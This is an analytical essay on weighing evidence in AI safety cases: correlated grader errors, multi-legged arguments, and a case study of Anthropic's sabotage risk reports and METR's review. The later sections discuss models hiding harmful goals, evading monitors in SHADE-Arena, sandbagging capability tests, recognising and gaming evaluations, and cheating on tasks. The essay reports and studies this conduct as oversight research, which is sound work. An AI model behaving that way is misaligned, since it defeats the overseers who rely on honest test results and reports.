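One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. The theory behind an argument can also be wrong, as can the model that applies it to the case. *Judicial Review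 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that most of the upper limit on its risk must come from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so extra uncertainty gives more reason to raise the estimate than to lower it. Ord and colleagues accept that for estimates in the middle of the range, extra uncertainty could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported.

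In N's case, the argument most likely to fail is that P is a valid guide to it. If d is the similarity doubt, r is N's rate if P is a valid guide, and s is N's rate if it isn't, then

N's expected rate = (1 − d) × r + d × s

Suppose a 5% doubt remains after all the tests, and the assessor would then allow for a rate of 1 in 1,000, the upper bound from N's own tests. The second term alone is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is five times N's limit. A longer record for P can't reduce this term, because it affects only r. Over 10 million tasks, N would be expected to cause at least 500 severe events, but its claim allows fewer than 100. To meet the claim, the developer must get the doubt below 1%, or below 0.9% if r is one in a million.

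The same assessor could truthfully report 95% confidence that N meets its limit. That statement leaves out how much harm N could cause if it exceeds the limit, and the expected harm to customers depends on both cases. An agent can therefore pass on a confidence level alone even when its expected harm is several times the limit.

N's own tests can reduce the doubt only if they closely match real use. If the assessor held the 5% doubt before N's 3,000 clean tests and trusted those tests completely, the formula of Bishop and colleagues would give a worst expected rate of 7.3 per million, which is within the limit. But much of the doubt concerns what the mock companies leave out, such as customers who give N more access than they gave P. Clean results in the mock companies can't remove that part of the doubt, but cautious early use with real customers can, as the section on staged release discusses.

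The developer can also limit the damage if the main argument fails. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recommends "backup" claims, which are weaker claims that an assessor can hold with more confidence. Evidence for a figure of 1 in 10,000 is useful even to a regulator who has already accepted 1 in 10 million, because it caps the risk if the lower figure turns out to be wrong. Suppose 30,000 clean tasks in realistic conditions showed that N's rate was at most 1 in 10,000, even if P were no guide to N. The developer could then tolerate about 9% doubt about similarity instead of 0.9%.

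### Whether such bounds are too pessimistic

Nobody believes that a system either meets its goal exactly or is just above the limit, so critics can fairly ask why a decision should depend on that prior, especially if the result keeps a safe product off the market. This is a real problem for systems that change often. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) observe in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that repeating substantial road tests for every new version of a driverless car seems unaffordable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety case.

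Salako and Muhammad reply that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow. If a bound seems absurdly high, the assessor must know something that is missing from the calculation, and can state and defend it. The reply is convincing when the assessor has such evidence, but otherwise a less pessimistic prior would only hide the lack of evidence.

Littlewood and colleagues also suggest using the bounds to check more optimistic methods. An assessor can calculate which beliefs would make the worst case match the optimistic result, then ask whether anyone holds them. To rely on P's record for N, a developer must in effect be more than 99% sure that P is a valid guide. That confidence would be hard to defend for the cloud jobs, given how much behaviour has changed between some recent models, though perhaps not for short programming jobs that P also did.

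A related objection is that if small doubts count, someone can block any project by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this objection to taking AI warnings seriously by noting that the claimed probabilities of AI disasters are far from tiny. The same reply applies to N, since a 5% doubt about similarity is ordinary.

The same article points out that doing nothing is often one of the options. If the developer holds N back, customers will keep using P, whose clean record could also be misleading. If there were a 5% chance that P's monitoring misses nearly all leaks, P's expected rate would also have a floor. A company that compares the worst case for N with the best estimate for P will tend to keep the older agent even when it is more dangerous.

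## Combining weak sources that may share a flaw

N's developer will have other evidence besides P's record, most of it inconclusive on its own. Suppose that N completes its mock tasks cleanly, scores well on a safety benchmark, resists a week of attacks by hired testers, shows no leak in a trial with the developer's own staff, and does well on a set of unusually long jobs. Suppose also that each of these five results had a 90% chance of being favourable if N is safe and a 45% chance if it is unsafe, so each favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2.

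An assessor who starts with a 10% chance that N is unsafe has odds of 9 to 1 that it is safe. One favourable signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 18 to 1, which leaves a 5.3% chance that N is unsafe. If the signals are independent, the assessor can multiply their likelihood ratios. Five such signals have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32, which raises the original odds to 288 to 1 and cuts the chance that N is unsafe to about 0.35%.

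Two tests count as independent here if unsafe agents that pass one are no more likely to pass the second than unsafe agents that fail it, and the same is true of safe agents.

### The ceiling set by a common cause

Suppose one language model grades all five results, and it can't recognise a leak when an agent copies customer data into a log file. An unsafe N that leaked only in this way would pass everything. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an unsafe N would pass for this reason, then

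P(all five favourable | unsafe) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.117

P(all five favourable | safe) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590

The likelihood ratio falls from 32 to about 5, and the chance that N is unsafe rises from 0.35% to about 2.1%. Engineers call the blind spot a common cause, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. The software fault in both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units was a common cause. Another is a model's tendency to recognise tests and behave better in them.

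More signals of the same kind can't solve the problem. However many there are, an unsafe N passes them all at least 10% of the time, and a safe N passes them all at most 100% of the time. The ratio of the safe rate to the unsafe rate therefore can't exceed 1/0.1, or 10, and the chance that N is unsafe can't fall below 1.1%. In this example, the ratio stays well below 10.

| Signals, all favourable | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the common cause |
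|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1.2 |

The ratio falls after five signals because even a safe agent would pass all 20 only 12% of the time, and an unsafe agent would pass them almost as often because of the blind grader.

A sixth favourable signal from the same grader would lower the ratio slightly, to 4.9. A sixth signal that didn't depend on the grader would double the current ratio to 10.1. Checking the grader would help even more. If the developer planted leaks in log files and the grader caught enough of them to reduce the 10% to 1%, the ratio for the original five signals would rise to 21.

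### How often language models make the same mistakes

Adding graders from other companies helps compensate for one grader's blind spots only if the models make different mistakes, and several studies have found that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the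 researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option may be more tempting than the others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was tempting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. It makes little difference to an assessor whether the models or the questions cause the agreement, since every grader could still miss a leak that looks like a routine backup.

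Models also tend to approve of mistakes they would make themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by comparing how often they give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct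 and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that their work covers multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish what causes the judges' bias. Still, N's developer would be unwise to use only a model from N's own family to grade it.

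### What a panel of graders is worth

The correlation between graders' errors gives a rough idea of how many independent graders a panel is worth. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders, a panel of k graders contains about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. No number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

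When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time, so a unanimous verdict justified odds of about 10 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. People also disagree on many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli got a similar result when the models had to choose the better of two responses, where together they were worth about two independent votes.

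Using better models as judges doesn't stop them from sharing errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between paired responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much weaker models.

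These figures can be used to estimate what a second grader would add for N, if graders' errors about leaks are correlated in the same way. If each of two graders misses a share m of leaks, the share they both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two strong graders each miss 8% of leaks. If their errors were independent, only 0.64% of leaks would get past both, but with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, 4.8% would. Replacing one of them with a weak grader that misses 34% of leaks, but whose errors have only a 0.07 correlation with the remaining strong grader's, would reduce the share to 3.6%. However, the weak grader would raise many more false alarms.

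This works only if a flag from one grader is enough to prompt a closer look. In a majority vote, the strong graders will outvote a weak one even when it catches a problem they missed. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strongest models was still more accurate than a majority vote of all eleven.

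### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers often support a claim with two different arguments, so that a flaw in one doesn't necessarily undermine the other. They call this a multi-legged argument. At the Sizewell B reactor, one leg relied on the quality of the process that produced the protection software, and the other on tests and analysis of the finished software.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second leg can add. In one example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and even if the assumption is true, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt. If the assessor gives no credit to a leg with a false assumption, one leg supports the claim with 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. With two legs, the assessor loses all support only if both assumptions are false. If r is the probability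 of that, then

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − r)

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%: if one is false, so is the other | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1%: the assumptions are independent | 89.1% |

The figures stay below 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat two sound legs as no better than one. They doubt that the assumptions would be independent, since learning that one is false suggests that people don't understand the system well. They also cite a study which found that physicists overstated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century, even though rival teams around the world were checking the results.

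*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a fuller model of a program that is supposed to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run the program many times, and a checker (the "oracle") decides whether each result is correct. In the verification leg, they prove mathematically that the program matches its written specification. The model assumes that a faulty checker misses every failure and that any program passes verification against a faulty specification. In the model, the two faults can also occur together, because people who misunderstand what the program should do may get both the checker and the specification wrong.

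A second line of evidence usually reduces doubt about a claim. In one example, each line alone leaves a 12% doubt, and together they leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%, about a third of the correct figure.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favourable evidence lowers confidence. In one, an expert is 99.6% sure that the program meets its target, but after it passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. The expert had expected a good program, but not a nearly perfect one. At the failure rate the expert thought most likely, the tests should have produced about seven failures. A faulty checker would explain why there were none, so the probability that the checker is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty checker also makes a faulty specification more likely, and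 the expert has much less trust in a program built to a faulty specification.

In another case, each leg raises confidence by itself, but adding verification to testing lowers it.

| Evidence | Confidence that the program meets its target |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 clean tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

This expert thinks that fewer than 1% of programs would pass verification against a correct specification, while any program would pass against a faulty one. Passing verification therefore raises the probability that the specification is faulty from 0.03% to almost 4%. The expert also believes that if the specification is faulty, the checker almost certainly is too, in which case the clean tests are not evidence. Verification is still useful without the tests, because the expert started with a 20% doubt about the program.

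Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these numbers are unlikely to match anyone's real beliefs, and they leave open whether such reversals occur in practice. Even so, if N does much better than its developer expected, the developer should check the grader before becoming more confident in N.

### Structured expert judgement

Most of the numbers in these calculations have to come from someone's judgement. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and then revise their figures. This makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in a report that all the experts have read. Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the estimates of those who do well. To test its experts this way, N's developer could ask them how often earlier agents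 failed tests whose results the experts hadn't seen.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried a version of Delphi in which language models replace the experts. They applied it to an argument that an AI system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. An outsider can rerun the process and read the models' reasoning, which is rarely possible with human experts. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that agreement between the models adds much less than their number implies. Cooke's approach would help, because testing the models on questions with known answers can expose a mistake they all share.

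### Dempster-Shafer methods and Zadeh's counterexample

Some researchers object that a single probability hides how little an expert knows. A reviewer who has seen no evidence about N and one who has seen strong evidence on both sides might both say 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory lets them give different answers. Each reviewer divides 100% among belief that N is safe, belief that it is unsafe, and an uncommitted part. The reviewer with no evidence leaves all of it uncommitted.

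Dempster's rule combines such opinions by multiplying them, discarding contradictory combinations, and scaling the rest up to 100%. If two reviewers each put 60% on "safe" and leave 40% uncommitted, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% remains uncommitted, so the combined belief that N is safe is 84%. The rule assumes that the reviewers have separate evidence. If they read the same test report, the second opinion adds little, and the combined belief should stay close to 60%.

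The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the rule can also go wrong when sources disagree. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The rule discards any diagnosis that either doctor considers impossible, so the tumour ends up with a probability of 100%.

Defenders of the theory reply that the doctors should not have ruled out each other's diagnoses. If each instead puts 98% on their main diagnosis and 1% on a tumour, and leaves 1% uncommitted, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and a tumour only 1.5%. This is a fair defence, but a conclusion that changes so much because of one percentage point is a poor basis for releasing a product. If one reviewer is nearly sure that N is safe and another is nearly sure that it leaks data, the developer needs to find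 out why they disagree before combining their opinions.

### Measuring confidence in a whole safety case

Researchers have also proposed ways to calculate confidence in an entire safety case from confidence in its parts. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report, reviews 12 such methods. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one uses weighted averages.

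Graydon and Holloway usually started by reproducing the example that a method's inventors gave. They then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible answer, and found one for nine of the 12 methods. Only two methods had been assessed empirically. One of the Bayesian methods calculates confidence in a computation as the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software matches that specification. With equal weights, a perfect proof based on a worthless specification would produce middling confidence in the computation, although such a proof supports nothing.

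A counterexample doesn't show that a method is worse than unaided judgement on average. But Graydon and Holloway think that the burden of proof is on a method's inventors, and that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system unless controlled experiments or historical studies support them.

Barrett and colleagues applied two simple rules to a small part of their cyberattack argument. That part has seven components, all of which must be true. One rule multiplies the components' confidence levels together, and the other adds up the doubts. By either rule, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 50 components, each would need 99.9%. They doubt that assessors can reach such levels when the components include judgements about uncertain future events. They expect the result might improve if several different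 arguments supported the same claim.

Both rules came from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have since stopped recommending them for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that the rules always give low confidence in the main claim and depend little on how the argument works. Their new method treats parts of an argument differently depending on how they are related. For example, if testing and code analysis address the same worry in different ways, using both can raise confidence instead of lowering it. They show that the method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is progress, but not the experimental evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Assessors must also still judge how different the supporting arguments are.

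Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the use of numbers, but give examples for and against it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk despite engineers' serious concerns about the rocket seals in cold weather. A confidence figure for N is most useful for finding the part of the argument that matters most, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss a specific unresolved concern.

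### A procedure for combining sources

The developer should start with a diagram linking each piece of evidence to whatever could make it wrongly favourable, such as a grader, a data set, a team or an assumption. Sources linked to the same cause belong in one group, even if they look very different. For example, P's record and the lack of complaints from N's first customers both depend on customers noticing leaks. P's record is also useful only if P is a valid guide to N, so it belongs with any other source that relies on that comparison. If a source belongs to two groups, the cautious choice is to merge the groups.

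Each group should then count once. Suppose the developer has eight favourable sources, each with a ratio of 2.

| Sources | How they could all be wrong | Ratio if independent | Ratio if the group counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five tests and trials | The grader doesn't recognise some leaks | 32 | 2 |
| P's record, and no complaints about N | Customers don't notice leaks | 4 | 2 |
| A review of N's permissions by security engineers | The engineers overlook a way to leak data | 2 | 2 |
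| All eight | | 256 | 8 |

If the initial chance that N is unsafe is 10%, multiplying all eight ratios would reduce it to 0.04%, while counting each group once would reduce it to 1.4%. Counting each group once is a cautious shortcut. A developer who can defend the 10% estimate for the grader's blind spot could instead use a ratio of 5.1 for the five tests, which would reduce the chance to about 0.5%.

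The developer can next look for evidence that would fail for a different reason. They could put fake customer records in N's workspace, each with a unique email address, and watch for messages to those addresses. This could reveal a leak that neither the grader nor the customers noticed. People could also check a random sample of the transcripts that every grader passed. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose, because agreement between graders can't reveal an error they all share.

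Unfavourable evidence needs a ratio too. If a safe N fails a signal 10% of the time and an unsafe one fails it 55% of the time, a failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.55, or 0.18, which more than cancels two favourable signals. In the example with three groups, one independent failure would raise the chance that N is unsafe from 1.4% to about 7%. Developers have a strong incentive to leave such a result out, and they may be bad at finding flaws in their own work. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outsiders who are explicitly asked to attack the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the established term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm what the developer already wanted to conclude.

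A missing result can also be evidence. Suppose the developer planned another independent test of N but reports no result, and that it usually publishes 95% of favourable results and 20% of unfavourable ones. If N is safe, the chance of a missing result is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%. If N is unsafe, it is 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 46%. A missing result is therefore 0.27 times as likely if N is safe as if it is unsafe, which raises the chance that N is unsafe from 1.4% to about 5%. A reviewer can take this into account only with a list of planned tests that the developer wrote before running them.

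## A real case: how Anthropic argued from earlier Claude models

Anthropic has already argued from predecessors' clean records, as N's developer would. Since October 2025, it has published a series of risk reports on its Claude models. They all rely to some extent on the continuity argument, which is that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models showed no warning signs in use. The claim concerns a standing property, whether the model has a hidden harmful goal, so there are only a few models to argue from. Outside reviewers have examined several of the reports, and the incidents of 2026 tested one of the argument's main premises.

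### The premises

The reports mainly cover sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could falsify results or plant a backdoor in important software. Anthropic worries most about "coherent" harmful goals, which a model pursues consistently across many situations while avoiding discovery.

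*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied the argument to Claude Opus 4. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been used very widely, including on Anthropic's own research systems. Researchers inside and outside the company had also spent at least several person-years looking for harmful objectives in it, according to the full report (Anthropic, 2025). They found no viable attempt at sabotage. Anthropic took this as partial reassurance about Opus 4, alongside its tests of the model.

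Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave the argument a more prominent place. It has six steps:

1. Customers and Anthropic's staff used earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work.
2. If any of those models had been coherently pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs.
3. It saw none.
4. Anthropic's usual training therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
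5. Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities.
6. Opus 4.6 is therefore very unlikely to have such goals.

Anthropic added that "this is not a fully general form of argument" and that the argument can't show in advance that all future Anthropic models will be safe. It works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs even though many people were looking for them. It also fails if someone poisons the new model's training data, since that could change the model's goals even if everything else stayed the same.

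The number of earlier models can't justify "very unlikely" on its own. As calculated earlier, even ten models known to be free of hidden goals leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one has them. Anthropic therefore made two further claims. Its alignment assessment, which tested and investigated the model's goals and behaviour, had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic considered none of the three claims sufficient alone. Based on all three and its safeguards, it rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low but not negligible", the same rating it had given Opus 4.

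### What a clean record proves about a model that might hide

The second step of the argument can be given a number. Let s be the probability that a model with a hidden harmful goal would have shown a warning sign by now, and that someone would have recognised it. If a model without such a goal never shows warning signs, its record is certain to be clean, while a model with one has a clean record with probability 1 − s. The likelihood ratio is therefore

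1/(1 − s)

| Chance that a hidden goal would have shown, s | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | Chance of a hidden goal, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 0% | 1 | 10% |

If s is zero, a clean record of any length is no evidence about whether P has a hidden goal. P's 10 million clean tasks are useful evidence only to the extent that they gave P opportunities to reveal such a goal.

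The value of a longer record depends on how the model behaves. If each harmful act has a 5% chance of being noticed, a model that misbehaves whenever it can has a 95% chance of being caught after 59 acts. A model that acts only once has a 5% chance of being caught, so a clean record favors a safe model over this one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. A model still waiting for a better opportunity has no chance of being caught, because it has not yet acted.

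Anthropic recognised that a model might judge the risk of being caught too great and so do nothing noticeable for many months. It thought this very unlikely at current capabilities, because it expected to see intermediate failures first, such as models trying to hide something and doing it badly. That expectation is reasonable if the ability to hide develops gradually, but if it developed suddenly, there might be no clumsy attempts to learn from.

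An assessor who isn't sure whether a model could hide can include that doubt in s. Let h be the probability that a model with a harmful goal could hide it completely, and suppose that a model unable to hide would be caught 95% of the time. Then

1 − s = h + (1 − h) × 0.05

The likelihood ratio is about 17 at h = 1%, 6.9 at 10%, and 1.9 at 50%. It can never exceed 1/h, so the strength of the clean record as evidence depends on the claim that the model can't hide.

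The alignment assessment doesn't remove this limit, because a model that can hide its goal in use may also be able to hide it in tests. Suppose the assessment also detects 95% of the models that can't hide their goals and none of those that can. With h at 10%, a clean record and a clean assessment have a combined likelihood ratio of 9.8. Multiplying their separate ratios as if they were independent would give 48.

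Everything so far concerns the earlier model. The fifth step of the argument, that the new model is similar to it, adds its own uncertainty. Let g be the chance that the new model acquires a harmful goal although its predecessor had none. Suppose the chance that the predecessor has a hidden goal is down to 0.6%, any such goal would carry over, and g is 2%. The chance that the new model has a harmful goal is then about 2.5%. Even if we were certain that the predecessor had no such goal, the chance would still be 2%.

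Rising capability therefore weakens the argument in two ways. A weak model's clean record is convincing because the model would have been caught if it had misbehaved, but such a model is a poor guide to a much stronger successor. A strong model is a closer guide, but it could have hidden its misbehavior, so its clean record is weaker evidence.

### Evidence that Claude models cannot hide well

Anthropic uses the term "covert capabilities" for the abilities a model would need to get around oversight unnoticed. In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's main tests of these abilities, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its written reasoning. Opus 4 had scored 0% in a similar setting, because it kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning even when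 told not to.

If each attempt had an 18% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a plan that required five such successes in a row would work only about 0.02% of the time, compared with 18% for a plan that required one. The pilot report likewise described its evidence as strongly reassuring about sabotage that requires long and reliable execution, but less reassuring about single acts.

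Another way to estimate s is to build models with known faults and see whether auditors find them. Anthropic has run several such exercises. In one, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given to versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The same method rated all four Sonnet 4 models with subtly harmful training as less aligned than normal ones. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three versions of Sonnet 4.5 that had been trained to sabotage, without flagging either of two harmless ones.

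Finding 7 of 10 suggests that s is about 70%, which makes the likelihood ratio of a clean audit 3.3. The 95% lower bound on s is 39%, which would make the ratio only 1.6. The other two results are better, but Anthropic had not made extensive efforts to help those models conceal their faults. It made such efforts only in an earlier exercise with Claude Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model, and human investigators still found the fault. The evidence about models that try to hide their faults therefore rests largely on one weak model. These exercises also measured s for audits, while the continuity argument depends on s for ordinary use.

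A model could also deliberately do badly in tests of covert capabilities, which is called sandbagging. A model with a harmful goal would have a reason to appear bad at concealing things, so an assessor can't fully rule out concealment by asking the model to demonstrate it.

### Tests for whether a later model is covered

A risk report can go out of date quickly. Anthropic stopped collecting most evidence for the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finished it on 26 October. In between, it released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. So Anthropic listed the assumptions behind its conclusion, with examples of what would call each into doubt. It used a similar list for Opus 4.6.

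One test counts episodes of reinforcement learning. In each episode, a model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

| What the report assumes | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | Five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the last covered model, or gains from earlier training worth a fivefold rise in computing power |
| The audit methods still work | A gain in reasoning worth at least three months of early-2025 progress |
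| Researchers can read the model's reasoning | A competitive model that does dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text |
| Safeguards can cope with the model | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena (Opus 4.6 report only) |
| People can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of its behaviour in a risky setting |
| Anthropic has audited the model | Wide use of a newly trained version without a new audit |

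The last item has an exception for updates that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning effort and that Anthropic has good reason to think won't change the model's behaviour.

If a model fails one of these tests, the old report no longer covers it without further evidence, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous. After a shorter audit, Anthropic decided that the report covered Opus 4.1, a moderate improvement on Opus 4. The report didn't cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because both were better at noticing when they were being tested, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable.

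The list is better than saying only that the new model is "similar", because a reviewer can check most of it. But some of the limits are generous. A model's SHADE-Arena score could rise from 18% to 58% without crossing the 60% line. The training limit also allows drift, because it compares each model with the last one covered, not with the original. Three successive releases could each use four times as many episodes as the one before and stay within the limit, though the third would use 64 times as many as the original. The limit on reasoning gains would stop such a chain because it is measured from the model in the report, but there is no agreed way to measure three months of early-2025 progress.

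### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR had unusually good access for an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave it the full report and answered more than two dozen questions, but could have vetoed publication. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons for that conclusion.

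On continuity, METR concluded that scale and training had changed too much since Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance. It based this on confidential details from Anthropic and its own very uncertain measurements of the two models. It also thought Anthropic should have supported the claim of similarity with experimental evidence, such as earlier cases where comparable changes had left a model's behaviour much the same. In terms of the calculation above, Anthropic had given no measured value for g.

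Anthropic did have some indirect evidence. When its researchers tried to create harmful models, small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or well-hidden goals. But those studies mostly used weaker models, and they didn't test the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations came closer to what METR wanted, though only for common kinds of misbehaviour.

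METR also had evidence that the two models differed. While measuring how long a task each could complete, it found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warned that neither comparison was rigorous, because the set-up and the checks for cheating had changed. Cheating on a task is also far from sabotage, but a claim that the models are similar should cover traits like this.

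METR classified its objection about continuity as minor, meaning that it was very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. It had more serious doubts about whether Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals from the assessment, and recorded its view on that claim as "uncertain". METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor competently when it wasn't writing out its reasoning. But Anthropic had told METR privately that flaws in its SHADE-Arena experiments probably made Opus 4.6 look better at hiding than it was.

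METR accepted the low rating partly because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's argument. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of what it could do, and METR would have been less confident without that record. Public use provides direct evidence about Opus 4.6. It is good evidence of whether a model is much more capable than its developer thought, because many people try many different things. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model has a hidden goal and is waiting to act on it. This evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6.

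### Evaluation awareness

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in those whatever its goals, n clean tests count as only (1 − r) × n. A thousand clean tests would normally put the 95% upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at 0.3%. If the model recognised 90% of them, they would count as 100 tests, and the bound would be 3%.

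The share of conversations in which the model suspects a test is likely to be highest in the tests that matter most, such as tests for sabotage, because these have to give the model a chance to take high-stakes actions. In the pilot report, Opus 4 showed clear signs of awareness that it was being tested in about 5% of the automated auditor's conversations. It usually became suspicious because it doubted that anyone would let a language model take such high-stakes actions.

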